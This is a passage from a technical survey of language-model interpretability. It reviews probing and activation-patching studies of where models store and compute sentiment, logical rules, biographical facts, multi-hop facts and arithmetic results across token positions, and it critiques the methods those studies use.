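Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also applied every probe to all the tokens of a statement and took the class with the highest score at any token. The last-token probes became much worse, while the all-token probe held up. They take this to suggest that the last-token probes rely on cues that do not generalise. But a probe trained only on full stops was never trained to score tokens such as "the" or "city", and a single high score at one of a dozen such tokens is enough to decide the label. The test shows that a direction from the last token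 cannot be used at other positions, but not that the reading at the last token is wrong. The directions at the answer word and the full stop also differ in Vicidomini's models.

The all-token probe does not show where a model computes truth either. Its second stage excludes every token before the answer by design, and a high score at the answer means only that truth is readable there at the chosen layer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the state just before the answer along each probe's direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct answer than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the all-token probe, 0.155 for the difference of averages, and 0.411 for a last-token probe that fits truth and negation as separate directions. The method of fitting the direction seems to matter more for steering than the number of tokens the probe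 uses.

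## Sentiment and logical rules stored at punctuation

When a probe succeeds at a comma or a full stop, the information is present there, but the model may not use that copy, because later layers may take the same information from the original words. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues probed the layers of LLaMA models to find where sentiment is most strongly represented. Work of this kind can show only that the information is stored. To test whether the model uses the copy at a punctuation mark, one has to change the state there, leave the other tokens alone and see whether the answer changes.

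A model can use information stored at a token without having computed it there. Sentiment is a good example, because a model can answer using sentiment information that attention only copied to a punctuation mark.

### Removing sentiment everywhere and at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) began with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each review had either two positive words or two negative ones. At each layer, they looked for a direction that separates the states at positive and negative adjectives. Five methods, including logistic regression and a clustering method that uses no labels, found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

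The removal experiments use a direction chosen by its effect on the model's output. The method swaps the component along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative prompt, and adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's next word as much as possible.

They then tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. To remove sentiment from a state r, they replaced it with

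r + (m − r·d) d

where d is the sentiment direction, with length 1, and m is the average of r·d over the dataset. The new state has the same component along d in every review and is otherwise unchanged. The table gives the results when they did this at every layer, together with two comparisons. The logit difference is the gap between the model's scores for the positive and the negative answer.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
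|---|---|---|
| Remove sentiment direction at all tokens | 62% | −71% |
| Remove sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Replace whole state at commas with the average comma state | 81% | −17% |
| Remove random directions at all tokens | above 99% | less than 1% |

The abstract of the 2023 version reports these losses as 76% and 36% of above-chance accuracy. The model started 50 points above the 50% expected from guessing. It lost 38 of those points (76%) when sentiment was missing everywhere and 18 (36%) when it was missing at commas. The abstract's phrase "nearly half of which (36%)" is easy to misread because "nearly half" refers to the commas' share of the total loss (18 of 38 points, or 47%), while 36% is a share of above-chance accuracy. The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), gives the plain accuracies instead.

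The "nearly half" figure also depends on the measure, since the commas account for only a quarter of the fall in the logit difference (18 of 71). Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips, so the commas may matter most in reviews where the model was nearly undecided.

Either way, the model uses the copy of sentiment stored at the commas. Replacing the commas' whole state did about as much damage as removing one direction, so their contribution to this task seems to lie mostly along that direction. However, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment in general.

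### Moved sentiment can still determine the answer

Much of sentiment can be read from single words. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues clustered the states of training adjectives at layer 0, before any attention was applied. The two clusters correctly classified all the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs. A probe at the comma in "a dull, lifeless film" can therefore succeed as soon as one attention head has copied "dull" there.

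But the model must compute the effect of negation, as with the negated statements about cities. Tigges and colleagues compared the sentiment reading at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, using 27 short examples such as "Don't doubt it". With the clustering direction, the reading changed sign in 96% of them. The reversal appears at the negated word itself, though, so a later comma could simply receive the result.

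In the template reviews, the model moves sentiment between tokens and then uses it. Tigges and colleagues traced the answer in GPT-2 small to nine attention heads. Some attend from the end of the prompt directly to the adjective and the verb. Two heads in layer 7 copy sentiment from those words to the second "movie", in "This movie is", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there. The patching experiments did not show that sentiment at the adjective and the verb depended on the output of other components, so the words' own embeddings seem to be enough. A probe at the second "movie" would become more accurate at layer 7 because attention had moved the sentiment there, and that sentiment would affect the answer.

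### The role of commas across models and distances

Tigges and colleagues also used stories about two people. In one, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The model should continue with "excited" rather than "nervous".

They ran models on a story and its opposite, then swapped the value vectors (the content that attention heads pass on) at chosen tokens. They kept the attention weights fixed because a model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas, reducing the effect of the swap. The table shows the change in the logit difference for seven models.

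| Model | Words before the comma | Commas and full stops | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation matters in every model, but by very different amounts. In Mistral-7b its effect is six times that of the words before the comma, while in Gemma-2b those words have the larger effect. The two separate effects add up to the joint effect only in Pythia-2.8b. In Qwen-7b they add up to less than half of it, perhaps partly because the joint exchange also covers words after the comma, such as "joins". These figures therefore do not measure the share of sentiment held at each place.

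Full stops also mattered more, relative to the words before them, when more text followed. In another version, each preference ended in a full stop, followed by irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. With no added text, exchanging the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of exchanging the words before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This result comes from one template in one model, but it suggests that results for short statements may not carry over to long prompts.

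### Facts and rules at the full stop

Logical rules are a harder test than sentiment because no single word gives the answer. Chauhan and Geiger fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on RuleTaker, a dataset of short facts and rules followed by a question, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Their 2024 paper, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reports that the model gathers crucial information about sentences and rules at full stops.

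*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The models chose correctly among "True", "False" and "Unknown" in 27% to 45% of cases before training on RuleTaker, and in 93% to 96% afterwards.

The experiment takes one layer at a time and sets the states at chosen tokens to zero. If accuracy collapses when only the full stops and the question mark are zero, punctuation is necessary at that layer. If accuracy stays high when everything except punctuation is zero, punctuation is sufficient. Counting layers from 0, the results were:

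| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | first and last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The result for GPT-2 is weaker evidence about full stops than it seems. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the same last five layers, 7 to 11. Their prompts end with the question, so GPT-2 would normally predict its answer from the question mark. After the final layer, only the question mark's state can affect that prediction, so the question mark must pass both tests there however the model reasons.

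The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and they were sufficient in layer 7. They cannot contain the answer, because they come before the question and a causal model gives them the same states whatever the question is. At most, they hold the facts, the rules and any conclusions the model has drawn before the question.

The model's need for the full stops in the early layers also doesn't prove that they already hold a sentence's content, since it may need them just to mark where one sentence ends. Chauhan and colleagues separated these possibilities better in another experiment. They replaced the state at the first full stop with the state at the first full stop of another prompt, so that a boundary marker remained and only its content changed. For example, the original prompt might begin "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple.", with the question "Is Ben purple?"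 They measured how often the model gave the answer that the other prompt would require.

In GPT-2, this share peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was just above 20% in the earlier layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. In both models, exchanging the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at around the same depth. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the information moves from the sentence to its full stop in the first four layers. The full stop in DeepSeek thus seems to briefly hold a copy that the model uses, although punctuation passed both zeroing tests only in the first layer. In Gemma, the exchange had a negligible effect.

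### What zeroing does to a model

A state of all zeros never occurs in normal use, so a model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the missing information. In GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, zeroing the state also erases the token's position in the text.

Zeroing a token also does not take it out of the attention computation. If s(j) is the score for token j, its attention weight is

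A(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

In a model whose normalization and attention have no constant terms, a zero state gets a score of 0, so it still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum. If the last token gives a full stop a score of 3 and 30 other tokens a score of −2 each, the full stop receives 83% of the attention. Setting those 30 states to zero raises their scores to 0 and cuts the full stop's share to 40%, although its own state is unchanged. Attention blocking, covered in a later section, avoids this by removing the tokens from the sum.

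The error can also be in the opposite direction. Chauhan and colleagues note that models tend to give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. The sufficiency test sets that token to zero as well, which can shift a large amount of attention to the remaining tokens.

One of their own results suggests that such effects are large. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark's state was kept, but low when only the full stops were set to zero, which also left the question mark intact. Chauhan and colleagues kept the full stops at zero and restored one in 15 of the other tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy fell as they restored more tokens. They propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the mechanism, restoring correct information made the model less accurate, so a low score in this experiment need not mean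 that information is missing.

High accuracy is better evidence than low accuracy. A disrupted model can fail in many ways, but it is unlikely to answer most three-way questions correctly unless the remaining states contain the information it needs (provided that no single answer is right most of the time). So everything required for the answer has probably reached the question mark by layer 7 of GPT-2. This could help separate movement from computation. If a probe on the question mark kept improving after layer 7 with all earlier tokens zeroed, the model would have to be computing at the question mark, because no more information could come from the other positions.

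In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but not in the layers between. It is hard to see why the information would vanish and return twice. By the same reasoning as above, it was probably present throughout, and the disruption probably caused the failures.

The necessity test can also underestimate a state's importance, because later layers sometimes compensate when that state is missing. Chauhan and colleagues ran both tests partly for this reason. But compensation cannot explain their result for DeepSeek's last layer, where punctuation was sufficient but not necessary. If no layer follows the intervention, the answer depends on the state at a single token. Punctuation should then either pass both tests or fail both, depending on whether that token is a punctuation mark. Some of the differences between the models may therefore come from the set-up.

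Tigges and colleagues largely avoid these problems at the commas. They replace a component or state with its average, which is closer to what the model normally receives, and their control with random directions shows that the procedure itself does little damage.

### Choosing a token for a particular model

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed tokens from the input instead of altering internal states. Removing stopwords, articles and commas consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on BABILong-4k, which tests reasoning over long texts. Scores fell even when the researchers removed only irrelevant tokens. This is consistent with models using such tokens as storage, but a model might also do worse just because text without articles and commas is unusual.

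It is unclear why models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small models with short context windows compress more information into punctuation. Their own figures fit this poorly, because DeepSeek has the intermediate result but the longest window, at about 16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Gemma and 1,000 for GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues instead expect punctuation to matter more as contexts grow. Training may also play a part, since Chauhan and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 but only small added matrices in the other two models.

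Reliance on punctuation also depends on the task. Gemma-2b clearly relied on it in the stories about parties, whereas the Gemma model trained on RuleTaker hardly responded to a new state at the first full stop. An aggregation token that suits one model and task may therefore be a poor choice for another. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that their 70B model stored truth at the end of some kinds of statement but not others. A probe at Gemma's full stops might still be accurate, because information can be present there even if the model doesn't use it. But to find out what Gemma's answer depends on, a researcher would have to repeat the intervention on Gemma with the task in question.

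## Biographies and facts: the token at which knowledge first becomes readable

With real text, it is hard to know how well the words alone would predict a label. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. The employer determines the headquarters city, but the other five attributes are random and independent of the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small language models from scratch on short biographies of these people.

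A name such as Anya Briar Forger therefore gives no information about where she was born. A probe trained only on the name embeddings of half the people can do no better on the other half than guessing the most common answer, so the pooled embedding baseline for a name is at chance by design. If a probe can predict the birth city of someone in the other half from the hidden state after the name, the model must have retrieved the city from its weights.

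### Six positions in a biography

In the simplest dataset, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The first sentence names the person, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996.", and the rest use a pronoun. The main model, a 12-layer GPT-2, learned these texts almost perfectly and predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" It answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly.

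To find out why, they used position probing. They gave the model whole biographies and read its state at six positions, each the token just before an attribute, such as "on" in "was born on". At each position, a linear classifier predicted every attribute the text had not yet given. The model's weights stayed fixed except for a small trainable change to the table of input embeddings, E, which became E + AB. With a vocabulary of 50,256 tokens and states of 768 numbers, A is 50,256 × 2 and B is 2 × 768, so the change has rank 2 and can shift every token's embedding only along the same two directions. This adapts the model to the new task but cannot add facts about people outside the probe's training half. Because the altered embeddings pass through all 12 layers, the probe is only nearly linear.

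All the readings come from the last hidden layer, at different token positions. They show how much of the text the model has to process before an attribute is readable, but they cannot show at which layer it becomes readable.

The table gives the probe's accuracy at the first of the six positions, which comes before any attribute. The probe predicts an attribute's first token. Always guessing the most common first token would give 2.5% accuracy for the birth city and 37.0% for the university, since many university names begin with the same word.

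| Biographies in training | Birth city | University | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 5.9% | 38.0% | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 44.0% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 58.0% | 71.5% | 70% |
| Five rewordings, random order | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |

When the model was trained on each person's facts in varied wording and order, it could retrieve all of those facts as soon as the person's name had appeared in a biography. When it was trained on one fixed biography per person, its accuracy for the employer was between 1.2% and 2.4% at the second, third and fourth positions, no better than guessing, and then jumped to 99.5% at the fifth, just before the employer appears in the text.

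### What a single late position would have hidden

If Allen-Zhu and Li had probed for the employer only at the token just before it, probe accuracy would have been at least 98% for all four datasets in the table, although one of the models answers 9.7% of questions correctly and another 96.6%.

High accuracy at that token is almost guaranteed, because a language model's output layer is a linear map from the last hidden state to a score for each possible next token. If the model is about to write "Meta" correctly, "Meta" must be linearly readable from that state, so the probe only repeats the model's own next-token prediction.

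The model with one fixed biography per person did retrieve the employer from its weights, since the earlier sentences hold no clue to it either, but it needed those sentences to do so. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as flawed logic, such as "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, hence works at Meta". A question about Anya's employer gives only her name, which is not enough to trigger the retrieval. The employer is readable just before the text states it, but it is not stored at the name.

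The word a model is about to write can affect how accurately a probe reads a related fact. In the same model, probe accuracy for the headquarters city stayed between 13% and 15.4% at the first four positions and rose to 69.1% at the fifth. The text had named neither the employer nor the city by then, but the model was about to write the employer, which determines the city.

A curve averaged over many texts can also rise gradually when nothing builds up in any single text. In another dataset, each person still had one biography, but its sentences were in random order. The probe's accuracy for the birth city rose steadily across the six positions. The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy expected if the birth city were readable only when it is the next attribute. With m attributes still to come, it is next in 1/m of the texts, and guessing is right 2.5% of the time in the others,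 so the expected accuracy is 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × 0.025.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 19.2% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 36.8% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Expected if readable only when next | 18.8% | 22.0% | 26.9% | 35.0% | 51.3% | 100% |

Nearly all of the rise comes from the mixture of texts, which fits the model's score of only 4.4% on questions. The mixture also inflates the accuracies in the shuffled rows of the earlier table. The 58.0% at the first position corresponds to an accuracy of about 50% in the biographies where the birth city does not come next.

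### Probing with only the name

Even the first position comes a few words after the name, and Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that phrases such as "was born on" can themselves make the birth date more readable. They therefore added name-only probing, in which the input is the full name between a starting and an ending token, and the classifier reads the last hidden layer at the ending token. The change to the embeddings has rank 16 this time, because a bare name differs more from the training texts. Across the datasets, accuracy on this test closely tracked accuracy on the questions.

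In a further experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the single shuffled biography for each of the original people and added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. After further training on questions about the added people only, the model answered 86.8% of questions about the original people correctly, up from 4.4%. Both kinds of probe showed that the original people's attributes had become readable at tokens nearer to their names. The training text about the original people had not changed, so the difference lies in how the model had learned to store such facts.

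Name-only probing still does not show where the model retrieves the birth city. The ending token is the same for every person, so any information at that position that distinguishes people must have come through attention. The model may have retrieved the city at the last token of the name and moved it to the ending token, or moved the name and retrieved the city at the ending token. A probe on the last layer cannot distinguish these possibilities. Earlier experiments on models trained on ordinary text had used interventions at each layer to investigate this question.

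### Enrichment at the subject and extraction at the last token

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studies prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which makes the right answer less likely. They then restore one internal state at a time from a run without noise and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

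Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, but only in the final layers, where attention mattered more than MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention copies the result to the last token at higher layers.

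Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the transfer directly. For about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, they prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. Each block covered a sliding window of 9 layers in the same 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the last token receives the relation first and the subject later.

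The 60% drop is partly an artefact, because these models depend heavily on attention to the first token, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token accessible, blocking attention to the rest of the subject caused a drop of up to 40%, and the peaks came in the same order.

To examine what the subject's state contains before the transfer, they also passed it through the model's output layer, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the outputs of early MLPs to zero for ten layers reduced the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The model seems to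 add most of these attributes at the subject, using its MLPs.

The comparison with the embeddings is weaker than a pooled embedding baseline, because the output layer is not trained to read attributes from embeddings. The name "Pietro Mennea" looks Italian, and a trained probe could probably predict nationality from its tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by using random attributes.

Geva and colleagues looked at what attention adds at the last token. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the attention output in at least one layer scored the model's eventual answer above every other word. This fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. In the subject's state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among all words on average. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention extracts the answer instead of just passing it on.

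This extraction can still count as moved information. As with truth at the full stop, if the attention weights are the same for every prompt, a linear probe can read a company's owner from an attention output only if such a probe could already read it from the incoming states, mainly the state at the company's name. The low rank in the subject's state shows only that the model's output layer is the wrong probe for that position.

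With several relations, the model has to compute the answer from the subject and the relation together. The state at "Beats Music" may hold both its owner and its type of business, and the words "is owned by" determine which attention heads take which information from it. So a probe for "owner" at the last token would mostly show the layer at which that information is moved there, while a probe for "the correct next word" across many relations could detect the model combining subject and relation.

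The roles of MLPs and attention vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter in GPT-style models but reports that attention matters more than the MLPs in Qwen models. The two token positions may be more general. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. It reports the same two sites, an early one at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late one at the answer, mainly in attention.

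### Two facts in a row

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both names inside six models. They excluded prompts that a model could complete without the song or without the first relation, because it might be guessing from popularity or association.

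Their reading method, Patchscopes, inserts a state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and checks whether the description names the right one. Because this method uses the model itself to decode the state, it may recover information that a linear probe cannot. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, for prompts that the models completed correctly.

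| Model (number of layers) | Lennon, read at "Imagine" | Lennon, read at "is" | Ono, read at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

A researcher who read only the last token would be misled here. In three of the six models, Lennon appears there later on average than Ono, as though the model had found the spouse before the performer. At "Imagine", Lennon is readable between 5 and 11 layers earlier, and always before Ono. (The averages cover somewhat different prompts, because each reading succeeded in only some cases: 46% to 75% for Lennon at "Imagine" and 71% to 86% for Ono.)

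To detect the transfer, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They also looked for Lennon in the last token's state and in what attention and the MLPs add to it. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correct cases. The transfer happened, on average, at layer 29 in the 80-layer model and between layers 10 and 15 in the other models.

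The second step then happens at the last token, where much of the work in mental arithmetic also seems to happen. By then the model may have too few layers left, or the remaining layers may not hold the fact about Lennon's wife. Biran and colleagues tested this on prompts that a model failed even though it knew both facts separately. They took a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

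These percentages are generous, since one success among hundreds of pairs of layers is enough to count. They still suggest that a state can contain much of what an answer requires before the model has worked out the answer. But the inserted state can also attend to earlier tokens again, so the extra layers may add information as well as process what is already there.

### When phrases and facts reach the last token

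The depth of the transfer also depends on what the model is completing. Causal traces of about 40 short prompts in GPT-2 XL show information reaching the last token around layers 10 to 15 for memorised strings such as ".co.uk", roughly layers 15 to 22 for familiar English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and around layer 30 for facts such as the capital of Wales.

If someone probed the last token for the capital of Wales, accuracy might therefore stay low until about layer 30 and then rise steeply. Meng and colleagues found that in this same model the state at the last subject token has its strongest effect at layer 15, so much of the recall seems to take place there. The late rise would then show when the answer reaches the last token, rather than when the model recalls it.

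Recall may still account for some of the delay. Geva and colleagues found that the share of related words at the subject kept growing into the upper layers, so the model may not have finished retrieving by layer 15. The comparison of prompts is also imperfect, because the factual prompts tend to have more tokens between the subject and the end, and the model answers them with lower confidence. Checks on a few prompts suggested that distance has little effect on the layer at which transfer happens, but *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found a clear effect of distance for pieces of words in another model. It is safest to read a rise at layer 30 as showing only that the model has retrieved the fact somewhere and moved it by that layer.

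### Tracing a relation probe to its source tokens

A probe at the last token can partly show where its information came from. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) built probes whose predictions can be split exactly into contributions from the earlier tokens. The probes classify the relation between two entities, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river, at the position just before the model writes the second entity. The prompt first shows the whole sentence with the entities blanked out, so by that position the model has already processed every word that might express the relation.

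The probes take as input what individual attention heads add at that position, before the model sums these contributions. Because each head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, a linear probe's score splits into one part per token, plus a constant. Popovič and Färber calculate their TokenScore using the probe's weights for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the competing relations. A positive value means that a token supports the predicted relation over the others.

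With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes on these separate contributions were 90% to 91% accurate in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 75% to 87% for probes on the full attention state. When Popovič and Färber kept only the heads' contributions from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, which is consistent with the separate early transfer that Geva and colleagues observed.

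They then tested the probes on 16 relations, where performance was lower and varied widely, and checked whether the probes merely pick up words typical of a relation. In one correctly classified example, "crosses" has a high TokenScore, but so does "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without expressing it. They scored how typical each word was of a relation in the training examples and compared these values with the TokenScores. The rank correlation was only about 0.1, and the two agreed strongly in just 5% to 8% of the wrong predictions. They conclude that such words contribute but are not the main factor.

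This conclusion is probably too favourable. Close to half of the positive TokenScore fell on words typical of the predicted relation. The strict test covered only errors, but a shortcut that usually works would lead mostly to correct predictions. The probes were also more precise for relations whose example sentences were more alike.

Popovič and Färber caution that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. Even for the probe, it identifies a position rather than a word, because by the upper layers the state at "crosses" may contain information from the rest of the sentence. When the comparison happens in the attention weights, as in the heads that match a colour to a banana, TokenScore would attribute the result to the token the head attended to.

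## Mental arithmetic: computation at the last token

A model can retrieve a person's birth city from its weights at the name, but to answer 47 + 38 + 12 it has to combine three numbers from the prompt. It could add 47 and 38 at the second number, add 12 at the third, and move the total to the last token. Or it could move all three numbers to the last token and add them there. A probe at the last token would succeed in both cases, but experiments that restrict attention suggest that Llama models mostly add the numbers at the last token.

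### What becomes readable in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed this 32-layer model on prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = ". The probed token is the space after the equals sign, from which the model predicts the answer. Yan trained one linear probe on the embedding (L0) and a separate one on the state after each layer (L1 to L32).

| Property | Classes | Where accuracy rises |
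|---|---|---|
| Order of the numbers (larger first, smaller first or equal) | 3 | Early layers, with a peak around L10 for two-digit numbers and L14 for four-digit numbers |
| Whether there is a carry at a given digit | 2 | From about L14, close to 100% by L19 |
| Exact sum within a range of ten, such as 500 to 509 | 10 | Slowly from L8, then sharply from L16 to L19 |
| One digit of a three-digit sum | 10 | From the middle layers, with a plateau after about L28 |

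Yan also passed each state through the model's output layer, a method called the logit lens. The correct next token first ranked highest between L23 and L32, most often at L29.

Yan considers this sequence consistent with the model computing the answer rather than matching memorised patterns, and found largely the same order in other models of similar size. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a similar step in Qwen3-4B, where probe accuracy rises together for the column sum without the carry, the correct digit and the digit the model writes. But Yan cautions that the model may not use a feature that a probe can read. The curves also don't show whether the model added the numbers at the probed token.

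### Why the curves cannot separate arrival from calculation

The probed token is always a space, so Yan's curves have to start at chance. Attention may then have moved only the two numbers to that token.

Unlike the truth of "Paris is in France", a sum can be linearly readable from its parts. Suppose that attention has copied the numbers a and b to the last token in a form that lets a linear probe read their values. The probe can then give each candidate sum k the score

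2k(a + b) − k² = (a + b)² − (a + b − k)²

The left-hand side is linear in a and b, and the right-hand side is highest when k = a + b, so the probe would pick the correct sum even if the model had only moved the numbers. Similar scores would work for a carry, which depends on whether two digits add up to at least 10 (or two-digit endings to at least 100), and for the order of the numbers, which depends on a − b.

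A real probe might not learn such scores from a few thousand examples. But probes can read the numbers themselves at the last token. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) read both numbers there with 96% to 100% accuracy in bare additions. Merin proposes comparing a probe with a "copy ceiling", the accuracy of the same kind of probe given only the question's separate digits. Yan compares the probes with chance instead.

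If all pairs of last digits are equally common, a probe that reads only copied numbers can predict the last digit of a sum with at most 75% accuracy. The sums 100 + 200 and 105 + 205 end in 0, while 100 + 205 and 105 + 200 end in 5. As with the two cities and two countries, a score that adds a separate part for each number can get at most three of these four right. Every pair of numbers belongs to such a group of four, formed by changing one or both last digits by 5.

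Yan's digit probes are nearly perfect in the late layers, so by then the last token holds something the model has computed. Transfer between operations supports this: a probe for the hundreds digit, trained on additions, peaked at about 90% accuracy on subtractions and 80% on multiplications. If the probe had been adding up copied numbers, its output for 500 − 300 would have been 8 instead of 2.

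But this does not show where the model did the calculation. The answer has to be linearly readable at the last token just before the model writes it, as the employer was in the biographies. The model could have done the addition at the second number or the equals sign. Between L16 and L19, attention could then have moved the result to the final space.

The order in which the probes become accurate also may not match the order of the model's steps. For sums between 500 and 509, the last digit determines the exact sum, yet the probe for the exact sum is nearly perfect by L19, while the probe for the last digit of any three-digit sum levels off only after about L28. The second task is harder for a linear probe, and Yan used only 1,000 problems for it, versus 4,000 for each range of sums.

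A low accuracy curve would also have been inconclusive. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe was trained to predict the first digit of the answer a small Gemma model would give to three-digit addition problems. Its accuracy stayed low at all 26 layers, but it was trained on only 560 problems and may have missed information that was there.

### Making the numbers wait

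In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still do mental arithmetic after they removed most of the routes by which tokens exchange information. In mental arithmetic, the model writes the answer immediately as a single token. Their main test used Llama-3-8B on problems of the form A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100. With all routes intact, the model solves 99.4% of these problems.

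They first made every token wait, using a method they call context-aware mean ablation. Let m(x, t, W) be the state at position t after the first W layers when the model processes prompt x. They replaced this state with

E[ m(x′, t, W) | x′ₜ = xₜ ]

which is its average over prompts x′ from the same task that have the same token at position t.

For the second number in 47 + 38 + 12, the researchers run the model on many prompts in which the second number is 38 and the first is random, then average the states at 38. The third number doesn't affect these states, because a causal model cannot use later tokens. The average still reflects the number 38 and its place in a sum of three numbers, but it holds no information about 47, because it would be the same for any other first number. The final space is the same token in every prompt, so its average is one fixed state.

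The averaging delays only computation that depends on the specific numbers. The plus signs are the same in all the averaged prompts, so each state can still reflect the template up to that point. Mamidanna and colleagues wanted to keep this general preparation for the task, such as encoding that the prompt is an addition.

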